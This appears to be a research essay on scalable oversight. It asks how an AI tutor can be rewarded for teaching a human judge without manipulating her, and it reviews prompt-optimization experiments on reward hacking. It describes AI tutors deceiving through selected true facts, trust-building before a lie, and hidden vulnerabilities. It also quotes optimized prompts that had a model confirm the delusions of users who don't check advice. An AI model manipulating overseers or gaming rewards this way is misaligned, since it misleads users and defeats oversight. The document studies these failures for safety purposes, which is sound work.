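| Her approval | One that passes 30 bad designs | 60 | 70 |
| Her approval, with a threshold of 0.9 | One that passes about 3 bad designs | 33 | 97 |
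| Her stated probability | All checks pay the same | 0 to 60 | 70 to 100 |
| Approval by people it never taught | All checks pay the same | 0 to 60 | 70 to 100 |
| Her accuracy on a transfer test | A perfect one | 30 | 100 |
| Her approval, while a rival earns points for rejections | A perfect one | 30 | 100 |

#### Removing the incentive to change beliefs

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) proposes rewarding an agent only for effects that reach the objective by permitted causal routes. Developers label as a "delicate state" anything the agent should not use, which here would be the biologist's beliefs. They compare each action with a default action and count only the part of the difference that travels along the permitted route, while the other variables keep their natural values.

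Suppose she approves 60 designs before a round of training, and 75 after a new lesson and a new set of designs. Without the lesson, she would have approved 66 of the new designs. The path-specific objective then counts the gain of 6 from the new designs and excludes the gain of 9 from the lesson.

Nobody observes the figure of 66, so developers need a causal model of how she would have judged without the lesson. The method also leaves the delicate state unprotected. It removes the reward for controlling her beliefs, but the model may still change them as a side effect. The larger problem for tutoring is that the tutor's job is to change her beliefs, and this objective doesn't reward doing that well. It is better suited to the model that designs the proteins than to the model that teaches.

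Carroll and colleagues raise a related objection to judging an agent by the cognitive states a person would have reached without it. Such an objective leaves out any further improvement the agent could make to the person's judgement, and it can still reward influence. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his present ambition will urge him to become a poet, and this changes what he wants.

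#### Scorers whom the tutor never taught

Developers could avoid the causal model by having other people rate the designs. Lessons to the biologist can't affect their ratings, so the tutor has nothing to gain from misleading her. But these raters have the same knowledge gap she had before tutoring. In the persuasion example, they would reject all 100 designs. With real designs, they would reward whatever looks good to someone who hasn't had the lessons, and Lang and colleagues' results would apply fully to them.

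If they share her original misconceptions, the designs will come to fit those misconceptions. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar problem with a therapy chatbot trained on what its user, Charlie, wanted at the start. If he initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them even though he would later have questioned them.

Experts who already know the subject would be better scorers, but there may be none for the decisions where a tutor is most needed. Developers could instead ask outsiders to rate the lessons, but the outsiders would have to read the lessons first, so the tutor would have taught them too.

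#### Payment by transfer test

A tutor rewarded for the biologist's accuracy on new cases gets as much for a correct rejection as for a correct approval. If she gives probability p that approving a design is correct, her verdict is correct with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. This is a convex function of p, so by Kamenica and Gentzkow's rule the tutor does best with full disclosure. It gets 100 points for a perfect check and 70 for the check that won the most approvals, the same as it would get for saying nothing.

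But the test covers only cases with known outcomes, and a laboratory might have these for nine kinds of protein out of ten. A model rewarded for both the judge's test results and her approval of its designs can be expected to teach her well about those nine kinds and selectively about the tenth. Her excellent test results would then lead the laboratory to trust her judgment on the tenth kind, which she has learned least about.

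Using separate models for teaching and design would weaken this incentive. A tutor with no stake in the designs might teach the untested subject carelessly, but it would have no reason to slant the lessons in their favour.

#### Rival tutors

Developers could add a second tutor that earns a point whenever the judge rejects a design. Suppose the original tutor has taught her the selective check, and she is about to approve 60 designs, of which 30 work. The second tutor could prove to her that one particular design works. Only 29 of the other 59 work, so her probability for each of them falls to just over 49% and she rejects them all.

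The original tutor now gains by revealing more. As long as the judge is unsure about a design, the original tutor has a reason to continue if she is rejecting it, and the rival has one if she is approving it. Once she knows which designs work, neither can improve its position further.

This argument holds only if the tutors can prove whatever they know and the judge can absorb all of it. If neither tutor can prove its claims, the rival can get the other's claims rejected by raising unfounded doubts, and the biologist has to choose between two contradictory courses. If both tutors are copies of one model, neither can correct the model's errors. Having rival tutors also takes more of her time.

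#### Approval from every possible judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including ratings at each moment, ratings at the end and ratings by the person's initial self. They find that each objective either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious objective permits a policy only if the person would prefer it to the system doing nothing, in every cognitive state that some policy could bring about. For Bob, the only policy that meets this condition is doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues don't want to rule out all influence, since beneficial influence may be the main purpose of an educational assistant.

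The rule can forbid a good lesson even if it would satisfy the biologist both before and after she takes it. This is because the rule also counts the opinion she would have if a bad tutor had misled her, and forbids the lesson if that misled version of her would object.

### Correcting the feedback for the judge's beliefs

Developers could also leave the judge's mistakes uncorrected and allow for them when interpreting her ratings. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from an early experiment with a simulated robot hand. Evaluators watching a video sometimes thought the hand was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball, and so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. If developers had known what the evaluators believed, they could have credited the reward to grasping, which the evaluators thought they were seeing.

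In Lang and Forré's model, a human judge values behaviour by its features. Each feature i has a weight Rᵢ, which may be negative, and is present in the behaviour to a degree λᵢ. The true value is Σ λᵢRᵢ. The judge believes the degree is εᵢ, so her rating is Σ εᵢRᵢ. Developers who know ε can use her ratings to solve for the weights, then apply them to λ to get the true value.

One of their examples concerns computer code (the figures here are invented). A reviewer gives a valid program 3 points because she misses its security vulnerability. She gives another valid program −7 because she notices the vulnerability in it. These ratings imply that validity is worth 3 points and a vulnerability −10, so the one vulnerability she noticed is enough to correct the first program's score to −7.

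Now suppose she never notices a vulnerability in any program. Her ratings then don't depend on how much weight she gives vulnerabilities, so they are consistent with any weight, including a positive one. A system trained on the inferred weights might add vulnerabilities deliberately. Lang and Forré call this uncertainty the ambiguity, and prove that it disappears if the judge's beliefs about the examples vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur.

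Lang and colleagues tested a similar correction on their software examples with a simulated judge. The correction found the best policy in three of four cases, and standard RLHF found it in none. In the fourth case the agent still hid its errors, because the feedback was compatible with a reward for hiding them. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback in that case was also ambiguous.

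The method requires developers to know both what the judge believes and what is true. If they knew that a program had a vulnerability, they could tell the judge. Lang and Forré relax this requirement by showing that a richer model can stand in for the true one if a linear translation recovers the judge's features and beliefs from it, provided the feedback leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building such a model from large general-purpose AI models, though they call the proposal preliminary and haven't tested it. Information about what really happened would then come from inside a network, so developers would again have to find out what information a network contains.

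Tutoring makes the judge's beliefs harder to model, because every lesson changes them. If we used a model of what the biologist believed last month, we would misinterpret her ratings today. Lang and colleagues prove that, when there is no ambiguity, small errors about a judge's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. But a tutor trained on the corrected score would get the most reward from lessons that move her beliefs to where the model of them is least accurate, and its errors may not be small there.

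## Proposed criteria for telling teaching from manipulation

A tutor trained on approval may slant its lessons, but nobody can tell which ones from the reward alone. For oversight, we can define manipulation as influence on an overseer's beliefs that doesn't work by improving her grasp of the truth. An overseer with a knowledge gap can't apply this definition directly, because she would have to know the truth to see whether her grasp of it had improved. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed other criteria, some of which she may be able to use instead.

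### One procedure for teaching and deceiving

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, give a formal model of good teaching. A teacher knows the correct hypothesis h and chooses data d, such as a pair of examples, to show a learner. The probability of choosing d is

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α.

With α = 1, the value that Shafto and colleagues use throughout, the teacher picks examples in proportion to how strongly they would make the learner believe h. With α = 0, the teacher picks at random among the examples that fit h, and as α grows, the teacher settles on the most convincing ones. The learner assumes that the teacher chooses in this way and updates by Bayes' rule:

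P_learner(h | d) = P_teacher(d | h)·P(h) / Σ P_teacher(d | h′)·P(h′),

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses h′ that the learner considers. Each equation depends on the other. One way to solve them is to start with a teacher who picks at random, work out what a learner would conclude, work out which examples a teacher would then prefer, and repeat until nothing changes.

People teach roughly as the model predicts. In one experiment, students saw a rectangle on a board and marked points inside or outside it to help someone else guess its position. After adjusting for area, 87% of the inside points were in the corners and 97% of the outside points were in the band closest to the rectangle. Learners drew rectangles with inside points near the corners when they believed that a teacher had chosen the points, but not when they had picked the points themselves.

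Suppose a tutor uses this procedure to teach the biologist which doses of a protein are toxic, on a scale from 1 to 10. The toxic doses form an unbroken range of at least two doses, she considers all 45 such ranges equally likely, and the tutor may show her two toxic doses. Solving the equations from a random start leads to a convention in which the tutor shows the two ends of the range and the biologist concludes that the range runs exactly from one to the other. For example, if every dose is toxic, the tutor shows her 1 and 10, and she correctly concludes that all ten doses are toxic.

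If the tutor's target is a convenient range, 4 to 6, instead of the true one, and nothing else changes, the tutor still picks the examples that most increase her belief in its target, so it shows her 4 and 6. Both doses are toxic, but she wrongly concludes that a dose of 8 is safe. If she had assumed that the tutor picked the doses at random, she would have considered 20 ranges still possible and given dose 8 a 60% chance of being toxic. Because she assumes the tutor is helpful, she can learn a range from two examples, but the tutor can also deceive her with two true ones. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) make the related point that teaching helps children learn the target quickly but limits the hypotheses they consider, "for better and for worse".

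A tutor that has to tell the truth can't produce every false belief this way. If only doses 4 to 6 were toxic, it could not convince her that doses 1 to 10 were, because it would have to show her that dose 1 is toxic.

Warner, Stoess and Shafto (2011), in *Reasoning in teaching and misleading situations*, model a different kind of deceiver by setting α to −1. This informant picks true evidence that lowers the learner's belief in the correct hypothesis, without aiming at any particular false one. They tested the model with pairs of students and a boat, one to three tiles long, hidden behind a row of three tiles. The informant uncovered two tiles, and the learner guessed whether part of the boat was behind the third. When the boat was three tiles long, teachers uncovered both ends 98% of the time, which settled the question because the boats had no gaps. Misleaders left an end covered 99% of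 the time.

Learners who knew their partner's aim gave the right answer an average probability of 0.87 with a teacher and 0.51 with a misleader. In a second experiment, learners did not know the aim, and the averages were 0.80 and 0.46 after Warner and colleagues excluded 15 pairs who seemed to have misunderstood the instructions. These learners also rated misleaders as less helpful than teachers, so they could partly infer the aim from the evidence. But learners who knew their partner was trying to mislead them still did only about as well as guessing. Similarly, a biologist who discovers that her tutor is unreliable still doesn't know which doses are toxic.

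### Influence that bypasses or subverts reasoning

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) describes one account, on which manipulation is influence that bypasses the target's reasoning. Subliminal advertising would be a clear case if it worked as well as people imagine, because it would make people buy a drink without giving them anything to think about.

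In most real manipulation, people still deliberate about what to do, as they do when they respond to nagging or a guilt trip. But if we loosen the criterion to cover every non-rational influence, it includes too much. Smokers may learn nothing new from graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body, but few people would call those pictures manipulative.

On other accounts, manipulation makes reasoning go wrong without bypassing it. Massimo Renzo argues that the manipulator uses the target's own ability to respond to reasons but interferes with it, so that the target responds to them less well. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires, emotions or patterns of attention violate the norms that govern them. For example, beliefs should be true, and attention should go to what matters for the decision. A tutor that spent an hour on how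 quickly a design folds and a minute on its toxicity would violate the norm for attention even if everything it said was true.

This fits tutoring better, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "reason" can be understood in several ways and that these accounts need to specify one. The biologist who hears that doses 4 and 6 are toxic draws a sensible conclusion from the evidence she has, and goes wrong only because of facts she hasn't heard. The ideal judge in the Bayesian persuasion example also reasoned perfectly but approved 30 designs that didn't work. If "reasons" means the evidence a person has, neither tutor subverted anyone's reasoning. If it means all the relevant facts, both did, but an overseer would have to know those facts to notice.

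### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) survey definitions of manipulation and find four recurring features: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They explain how researchers might measure each feature and why each is hard to build into a definition.

A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so increases its reward in training. In a causal diagram of the training process, a path then runs from the system's actions through the person's beliefs or behaviour to its reward. This criterion applies to a recommender system that gets more reward when it makes its users easier to predict. It also applies to a system that chooses the order of maths exercises so that students learn more, and to a tutor that developers reward for a learner's results on a transfer test. Both of these teaching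 systems would be useless if their reward didn't depend on what students come to believe.

Carroll and colleagues say a system intends an effect if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective, which doesn't require a mind like ours. One possible test is to change how the system's actions influence people and see whether it adapts in a way that preserves its influence. This excludes a system that misleads someone by chance while trying random actions. But systems can also learn to mislead without planning anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries many versions of an interface and keeps whichever leads to more purchases. It could end up with tactics that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them, and training a system on approval could remove an inconvenient lesson in the same way. Michael Klenk's account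 covers these cases without requiring intent, because it defines manipulation as influencing people while disregarding whether the method reveals reasons to them.

Influence is covert to the extent that people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from the user, and measures the effects by shifts in users' beliefs. Good lessons also shift beliefs, so a shift indicates manipulation only when the experimenters already know that the system has a hidden objective.

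Covertness fits misdirection and gaslighting, which makes people doubt their own judgement, but not nagging, which is done openly. Much harmless teaching is also covert. For instance, a teacher may put an easy exercise before a hard one to build a pupil's confidence but seldom says so. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) concludes that covertness is a good proxy for manipulation but that relying on it sometimes backfires. For example, a tutor could disclose that it earns a point for each approval and still leave out the lesson that matters.

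Manipulation could be identified by the harm it does, since harm is what people most want to prevent. Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition on which an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. This excludes a novel that plays on its readers' emotions but leaves them no worse off. It would also miss a tutor who tricked the biologist into approving a design that happened to work, because she would be no worse off even though her judgement had not improved. Applying the definition also requires estimating what she would have believed without the tutor and deciding which changes were for the worse. Carroll and colleagues expect such decisions to be politically contentious in realistic cases.

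### Whether the learner would endorse the influence

Carroll and colleagues argue that people are being persuaded, not manipulated, if they know that someone is influencing them and meaningfully assent to it. They also suggest asking users after a change whether they approve of it. Together, these ideas suggest that an influence counts as teaching if the learner would endorse it once she knew what the tutor did, why, and what it left out.

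The maths student's tutoring easily passes this test, since he may have asked for the exercises. The biologist would object if she learned that the tutor knew all ten doses were toxic and showed her doses 4 and 6 to get her to approve higher ones.

The criterion fails when the influence changes the person who has to endorse it. Bob, whom a system converts to conspiracy theories to get better ratings, might learn exactly how it did so and be grateful. We could ask people beforehand, but then a student who dreads statistics would reject a course he would later value. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers dispute whether the judgements of a person's earlier and later selves can be compared at all.

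Full disclosure is also hard to get. If only the tutor knows what it left out, the overseer has to rely on the tutor for the disclosure as well as the lessons.

### Whether the method would also work for a false claim

The philosopher Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", so a bad reason may work as well as a good one. Moti Gorin similarly describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. We can turn these accounts into a test by asking whether the same method would have convinced the learner if the claim had been false. If it would have, her conviction is no evidence that the claim is true. The proposal to train people against manipulation uses the same idea to separate symmetric techniques from asymmetric ones.

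The test works well for tone. Unlike a proof that the learner can check line by line, an authoritative tone helps a false answer as much as a true one. Carroll and colleagues mention an observation that language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong, and suggest that such language may win approval from human raters.

Ordinary testimony is a counterexample to the criterion. If an honest tutor tells the biologist that a protein loses its shape at 62 °C, she believes it, but she would have believed 72 °C just as readily. Under the criterion, telling people facts they can't check would count as manipulation, although most education includes many such facts.

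The result also depends on how we describe the method. We could describe the honest tutor's lesson as "showing the two ends of the toxic range", which can't teach a false range. We could also describe it as "showing two toxic doses to someone who assumes that they are the ends", which can teach the true range or any smaller range inside it. The second description is the right one for an overseer because it includes only what the learner can observe, but it makes honest teaching look worse than it is.

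### Whether the learner can judge new cases

Philosophers of education face a similar problem with indoctrination. *The Problem of the Criteria of Indoctrination* describes indoctrination as instilling beliefs in a student in a way that bypasses free and critical deliberation, and says the difficulty lies in recognising it. Ranalli's *Indoctrination* (2022) divides theories of indoctrination into those about what people teach, how they teach it and what results.

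A tutor can drill a student in true statements that the student never learns to question, so theories that define indoctrination by its content don't help much here. In method-based theories, as described in the Blog of the APA's *the limits of indoctrination talk* (2026), the test is whether teachers instil beliefs without regard for argument or evidence. In some outcome-based theories, it is whether students can think critically about the subject later. Casement (1983) argues in *Another Look At Indoctrination* that teachers can indoctrinate without intending to, and that the debate over method, content and intention neglects the learner's experience. James Lang writes in *The DDI, ESK, and ME* that, according to most of the literature, indoctrination leaves students with a "stunted rationality" or with beliefs they hold in a defective way.

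For an AI tutor, this suggests asking whether the learner can now judge new cases, including cases that count against the teacher. Such cases are necessary because students who have memorised a doctrine may apply it fluently to new examples and go wrong only where the doctrine is wrong. A biologist who has learned well should be able to reject the tutor's bad designs. A tutor fails this test if it makes her confident about one design without making her better at judging others.

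Some harmless influence fails this test. A colleague who warns someone that a bottle has the wrong label hasn't manipulated them, even though the warning gives them no general ability. The test can also miss manipulation, as when a tutor misleads a student only about the one kind of protein that the test leaves out.

### The criteria applied to three tutors

Some philosophers doubt that any definition of manipulation can work. In a 2025 book that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, Shlomo Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster concept, meaning that an influence can have more or fewer of its typical features, with none required and no sharp boundary. Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes, identifying what people object to in an influence matters more than agreeing on a definition. Her approach suits oversight because each criterion above has different counterexamples.

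Three hypothetical tutors use different methods. The selective tutor makes only true statements, such as "doses 4 and 6 are toxic". The conceptual tutor teaches the biologist to sort proteins by a property it calls "latching", which matches nothing she learned before, and she gives up some of her old categories. The trust-building tutor gives her fifty accurate lessons and then a false one about a design it wants her to approve.

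| Criterion | Selective tutor | Conceptual tutor | Trust-building tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypasses or subverts reasoning | Subverts it, if reasons include facts she hasn't heard | Unclear, because the lessons change what she counts as a reason | Subverts it in the last lesson |
| Covert, intended, incentivized or harmful | Covert about what it omits, and harmful if she approves a toxic dose | Often open, with intent hard to detect | Covert about its aim, with intent and an incentive |
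| Endorsed after full disclosure | No | May depend on whether she answers before or after the lessons | No |
| Would work for a false claim | Yes, for some false claims | Yes, unless she can check the concept against results | Yes, once she trusts the tutor |
| Gives an ability to judge new cases | Not for doses outside 4 to 6 | Perhaps, if the concept predicts results she already understood | Yes, except on the subject of the last lesson |

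#### True but selected statements

Carroll and colleagues give an everyday example of selection: telling someone about real plane crashes to keep them off a plane. Even accurate nutrition labels may influence shoppers through what they include, perhaps by making them think about health instead of taste. Every lesson leaves almost everything out, so omission alone can't be what is wrong with the selective tutor. The problem is that the omitted facts would have changed the biologist's verdict. Endorsement after full disclosure fits this case best because disclosure includes those facts. The new-case test also works if it includes a dose such as 8.

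#### A new conceptual scheme

A change of concepts isn't suspicious in itself. Eighteenth-century chemists came to understand burning better by replacing phlogiston with oxygen. Carroll and colleagues note that major discoveries have shifted human ontologies, the sets of things people take to exist, and that AI systems may use ontologies unlike ours. Intent would then be harder to detect, because a system's planning might not look like planning to influence a person, even if that is its effect.

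Asking the biologist whether she endorses the lessons is also of little use. Before the lessons, she can't understand a full disclosure about latching, and afterwards she may judge them in the tutor's own terms. Testing her on new cases works better, but she has to predict outcomes she understood before the lessons. Correctly predicting which proteins make animals ill would show that the concept has taught her something, unlike predicting which ones the tutor will call latched.

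#### Trust before deception

Shakespeare's Iago works like the trust-building tutor. He wants Othello to regard him as a friend, and Othello's trust makes the lies effective. Trusting an informant with a good record is normally reasonable. Shafto, Eaves and colleagues model learners who judge how helpful and knowledgeable an informant is, and their model reproduces young children's ability to use past accuracy to decide whom to trust.

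An invented example shows where this reasoning fails. Before any lessons, the biologist thinks there is a 90% chance that her tutor is honest and always right, a 9% chance that it is careless and right half the time, and a 1% chance that it is accurate only until it has something to gain. She checks ten lessons, and all are correct. The probability that the tutor is careless falls to about 0.01%, the probability that it is honest rises to 98.9%, and the probability that it is accurate only until it has something to gain rises slightly, to 1.1%. Forty more correct lessons would not help her tell the last two kinds of tutor apart, because both would teach those lessons correctly.

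The false-claim test doesn't separate them either, because after fifty correct lessons an honest tutor could also convince her of something false if it tried.

### What an overseer can check without knowing the truth

Harm and subverted reasoning are hard to check because both depend on facts that the overseer may lack. Endorsement is also hard to check unless someone other than the tutor knows what the tutor left out. Cruder influence is easier to find, because someone who knows no biology could read the transcripts and notice flattery, pressure or an attempt to make the biologist doubt her own judgement.

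An overseer can partly check for covertness by asking the biologist what she thinks the tutor is trying to achieve and comparing her answer with what developers reward the tutor for. Carroll and colleagues warn that people may be mistaken about how a system works, that even its designers don't fully understand it, and that asking people whether a system has changed them may prompt them to say yes.

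Developers can check a model's incentives without knowing anything about proteins, because they know what they reward. Good tutors also have an incentive to change beliefs, so the check is whether the reward depends on which verdict the learner reaches. It does when the model is rewarded for approval, but not when it is rewarded for the learner's results on a transfer test. This check can miss manipulation that a model learned by imitating human writing, which Carroll and colleagues consider the simplest way for manipulation to arise in language models.

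An overseer can also apply the false-claim criterion without knowing which claim is false. Suppose the tutor teaches one group of judges that a design is safe and another group of the same size that it isn't. If 80% of each group end up believing what the tutor taught them, the method has convinced most of one group of something false, whichever claim is true. If the tutor succeeds with only one group, the result is harder to interpret, because the true claim may have been easier to teach or both groups may have started with the same prejudice.

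A transfer test doesn't require knowing the truth about the decision at hand either, but it should include designs the tutor favoured that later failed in the laboratory. Researchers have used versions of both tests in experiments that measure understanding separately from confidence.

Both tests assume that the tutor teaches the same way whether or not the outcome is known. The trust-building tutor breaks this assumption if it can tell which of its lessons someone will check. The only early warning may then come from examining what the tutor is rewarded for, since a tutor that gains from a particular verdict has a reason to wait for an unchecked lesson before manipulating the overseer.

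## Experiments with models as teachers, learners and judges

Researchers can test parts of these proposals without recruiting people by using a weaker language model in place of the overseer. Such experiments are cheap, and researchers can choose questions whose answers they know. Little of this work bears directly on learned priors. A reader of *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (2026), by Biddulph and Carroll, noticed "big similarities" to imitative generalization, on which the reader knew of no empirical work. The paper aims to make a model's bad habits easier to see, but its method, like imitative generalization, searches for a text that captures what can be learned from the data.

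### Storing what a model learns in a prompt

Reinforcement learning stores what a model learns in its weights. If the reward function has a flaw, the model may learn to exploit it, which researchers call reward hacking. Developers often look for this in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. But a model may not need to write out its reasoning to make a simple choice, and what it does write covers only the current task, so a strategy for rare inputs can stay hidden until such an input appears.

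Biddulph and Carroll keep the model's weights fixed and change only its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each task. They use a method introduced in *GEPA* (2025), short for Genetic-Pareto. One model, the executor, attempts many training tasks, and a reward function scores each attempt. A second model, the optimizer, reads the tasks, attempts and scores, then proposes a better system prompt. The procedure keeps the best-scoring prompts and repeats. According to *GEPA*, language models understand records of these attempts well, so learning by reflecting on them can make better use of what the models already know than standard reinforcement learning does.

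The experiments used three environments with deliberately flawed reward functions:

- In Hinted MMLU, the executor answers multiple-choice exam questions, half of which contain a hint towards a wrong answer. It earns reward for following the hint if there is one and for answering correctly otherwise. A model that ignored the hints and got everything right would earn the reward on only half the questions.
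- In Targeted Sycophancy, simulated users ask about false or speculative ideas. Notes on past conversations show whether each user checks AI advice or follows it uncritically. The reward function favours agreement with the trusting users.
- In Word Chain, the executor links words through familiar phrases, as in ROCK, ROLL, DICE, and then criticises its own chain. A model that grades the chain also reads the criticism, so admitting a weak link can cost reward.

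Targeted Sycophancy is the most relevant to tutoring because it rewards a system for misleading exactly the people who won't check what it tells them.

Biddulph and Carroll compared executors using optimized prompts with models trained by reinforcement learning, across a range of hacking rates. They checked whether the optimized prompts described the exploit and whether the trained models mentioned it in their chain of thought. In all three environments, most of the prompts that led to frequent hacking described the exploit, while trained models that hacked about as often mentioned it less consistently.

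In one prompt from Targeted Sycophancy, the executor was to treat a user's suspicion as a delusion if the notes showed that the user consulted doctors or lawyers and cross-checked facts. If the user acted on advice "without review", it was to confirm the suspicion and cite hidden knowledge or advanced technology. The trained models sometimes admitted in their reasoning that they didn't believe what they were telling a user, but very rarely mentioned treating users differently based on trust. Someone reading that reasoning might notice a few dishonest answers without discovering the rule that produced them.

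The comparison favours prompts somewhat, because Biddulph and Carroll chose environments where a model can hack without reasoning about it. Exploits in programming tasks usually take planning and often show up in the chain of thought.

#### Removing the bad instructions

Developers can delete a strategy once it is written in a prompt. Biddulph and Carroll had a language model remove the instructions that described hacking and keep the rest. This generally lowered the flawed reward and the hacking rate, and improved performance on what they actually wanted. In Targeted Sycophancy, for example, the edited prompt still advised citing psychology, stress and fatigue and recommending professional help, but no longer divided users into sceptics and believers.

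Some edits left behind phrases that caused hacking indirectly. One recommended jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance", which tended to make the executor support users' beliefs with pseudoscience. Another, in Hinted MMLU, described the executor as a logic engine that interacts with a grading script. This made the executor copy more often from hints that were fake grading scripts. In these cases, the edits reduced hacking but did not stop it.

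Biddulph and Carroll think a careful person could catch such phrases, since each run produces only one prompt to inspect. That may be true of the jargon, which looks odd in advice to a worried user. The sentence about the grading script is harder to catch, because its effect depends on how a particular model responds to it. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues that one line can change a model's behaviour substantially while a long addition may do little. Limiting how much of a prompt an optimizer may rewrite therefore doesn't limit how much the model's behaviour changes.

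This problem should be smaller in imitative generalization, where people both judge the guidebook and follow it. A person who reads "look for thick fur" can roughly predict how another person will apply it. But once networks are imitating the people, the same doubt applies to any guidebook that the networks process differently from people.

#### Learning from a trained model

A prompt optimizer makes a few large changes, while reinforcement learning makes many small ones, so the optimizer may miss strategies that reinforcement learning finds. Biddulph and Carroll therefore trained a teacher model by reinforcement learning on the same task and showed the optimizer examples of the teacher's work. The examples improved the optimizer's prompts, even when they left out the teacher's chain of thought. Developers could use the same method to turn some of what an already trained model has learned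 into readable instructions.

The result is close to what the overseer of a more knowledgeable model needs, because it moves knowledge from one model's weights into a text. But the text contains only what the optimizer detected in the examples. A protein model could make good predictions in every example without the optimizer identifying how it made them.

In two of the three environments, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. Two explanations are possible, with different implications for z. Some of the trained models' strategies may be hard to express in words, which is Barnes's worry about written guides to dog breeds. Or suitable words may exist, but the search failed to find them. A reader of the paper suggested comparing the internal activity of the trained and prompted models, and using interpretability tools to describe the difference. If this revealed something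 missing from the prompt, developers could add it and continue the search.

The prompt may also omit a habit that the executor already has. In an early version of Word Chain, the instructions asked for a "ruthlessly critical" assessment, but the executor often wrote no criticism even before any optimization, so the optimizer did not need to tell it to hide flaws. Biddulph and Carroll solved this by asking for as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid. A guidebook could also omit such a habit. If labellers already tended to call any dog on snow a husky, the best guidebook for D would not need to mention snow, and its readers would not find the mistake.

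### What the experiment shares with imitative generalization

The system prompt corresponds to z, the executor to the person who reads it, and the reward to the fit with D. The executor's weights stay fixed, so any improvement has to come from the text, as Barnes required of z.

The main thing missing from GEPA is the human judgement of how plausible z is, which is the first term of the objective. GEPA does have a kind of prior, because its optimizer is a language model and tends to propose changes that look sensible, but this is a network's prior, which Christiano wanted to replace.

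Developers bring in some outside judgement when they delete bad instructions, but only after the search has finished. Suppose the search finds one prompt that scores 90 with an exploit and would score 60 without it, and another that scores 70 without any exploit. A search guided by reward alone keeps the first prompt, whose score falls to 60 when developers delete the exploit. If the search had penalized the exploit, it would have kept the prompt that scores 70.

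A human prior on its own might not have prevented the hacking either. People reject Barnes's snow rule because it is implausible. In Hinted MMLU, the rule "give the hinted answer" correctly describes what earns the reward, and people who saw a few scored examples would find it believable. They would reject it because they don't want a model to behave that way. Learning the prior is meant to choose between explanations of good data, so handling a flawed reward requires a separate judgement about what is desirable.

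The experiments also don't test the step from D to D\*, since they compare prompts and trained models within each environment. A direct test could use models in place of people. Experimenters would search for a guidebook to huskies on snow, with and without a plausibility score from a second model, then compare how many correct labels the resulting guidebooks produce for huskies on grass.

### How well a search through text works

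Prompt optimization gives some idea of how hard it is to find a good z, because developers already use it on many tasks. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, report that its effectiveness varies widely from task to task. To explain this, they split the variance of the reward into two parts. If R is the reward and p the system prompt, the split is

Var(R) = E[Var(R | p)] + Var(E[R | p]).

The first part comes from chance, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. The second comes from real differences between prompts and is the only part a search can use.

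Suppose one prompt leads to a correct answer 50% of the time and another 80%. About 18 attempts with each are enough for the expected difference to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for distinguishing a real difference from chance. If the second prompt succeeds only 52% of the time, about 5,000 attempts with each are needed. A sentence about one weak regularity in protein folding would improve predictions only slightly, so it might take thousands of trials to determine that it belongs in z. A large library would contain many such sentences.

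A search can also start from a bad prompt and make it worse. *Reflection in the Dark* (2026) describes a run of GEPA on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, that began with a defective prompt. Accuracy fell from 23.81% to 13.50%. The paper's own method, VISTA, forms hypotheses about what is going wrong in a separate step from rewriting the prompt, tests several hypotheses in parallel and sometimes restarts at random. It reached 87.57% from the same defective prompt, so there was a much better prompt that GEPA did not find. This makes it more likely that the search was at least part of the reason Biddulph and Carroll's prompts fell short of reinforcement learning, though mathematics problems are a different kind of task.

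*Reflection in the Dark* also objects that GEPA's search is a black box even though the prompts are readable. A developer can see that a sentence was added but not which failure it was supposed to correct. VISTA labels each hypothesis, so a person can see why the text changed. If a guidebook is too long to read in full, such a record could help people decide which passages to examine first.

Scoring errors also affect the text. Wahi describes a deployed system in which a model judge checked the reasons given for each answer. Changing the prompt to use the judge's preferred vocabulary raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects stayed the same. In a separate incident, corrupted labels led the optimizer to remove correct compliance rules. This is a real counterpart to the mislabelled dachshunds that shifted the choice towards the snow rule. Both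 are single incidents without a controlled comparison, so they don't indicate how often such failures happen.

### Models that teach weaker models

*Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (Saha, Hase and Bansal, 2023) studies something closer to tutoring than a prompt, which is the same for every reader and every task. One language model, the teacher, explains questions to a weaker model, the student. Because communication takes resources, the teacher can explain only a fraction of the questions.

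The explanations improved the student's answers. They helped more when the teacher used a model of the student to estimate which questions would benefit most, and used its limited number of explanations on those. Explanations tailored to a particular student also worked better than general ones. These results support Kim and colleagues' claim that a tutor benefits from knowing what its learner knows, although the 2023 models were far weaker than current ones.

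An explanation can give away the answer to the question it explains, so a gain on that question may not show that the student has learned anything. As a simple test of transfer, Saha and colleagues also tested students on later questions that the teacher had not explained, and found that they improved on those too. However, the new questions came from the same kind of task, and the experimenters knew all the answers.

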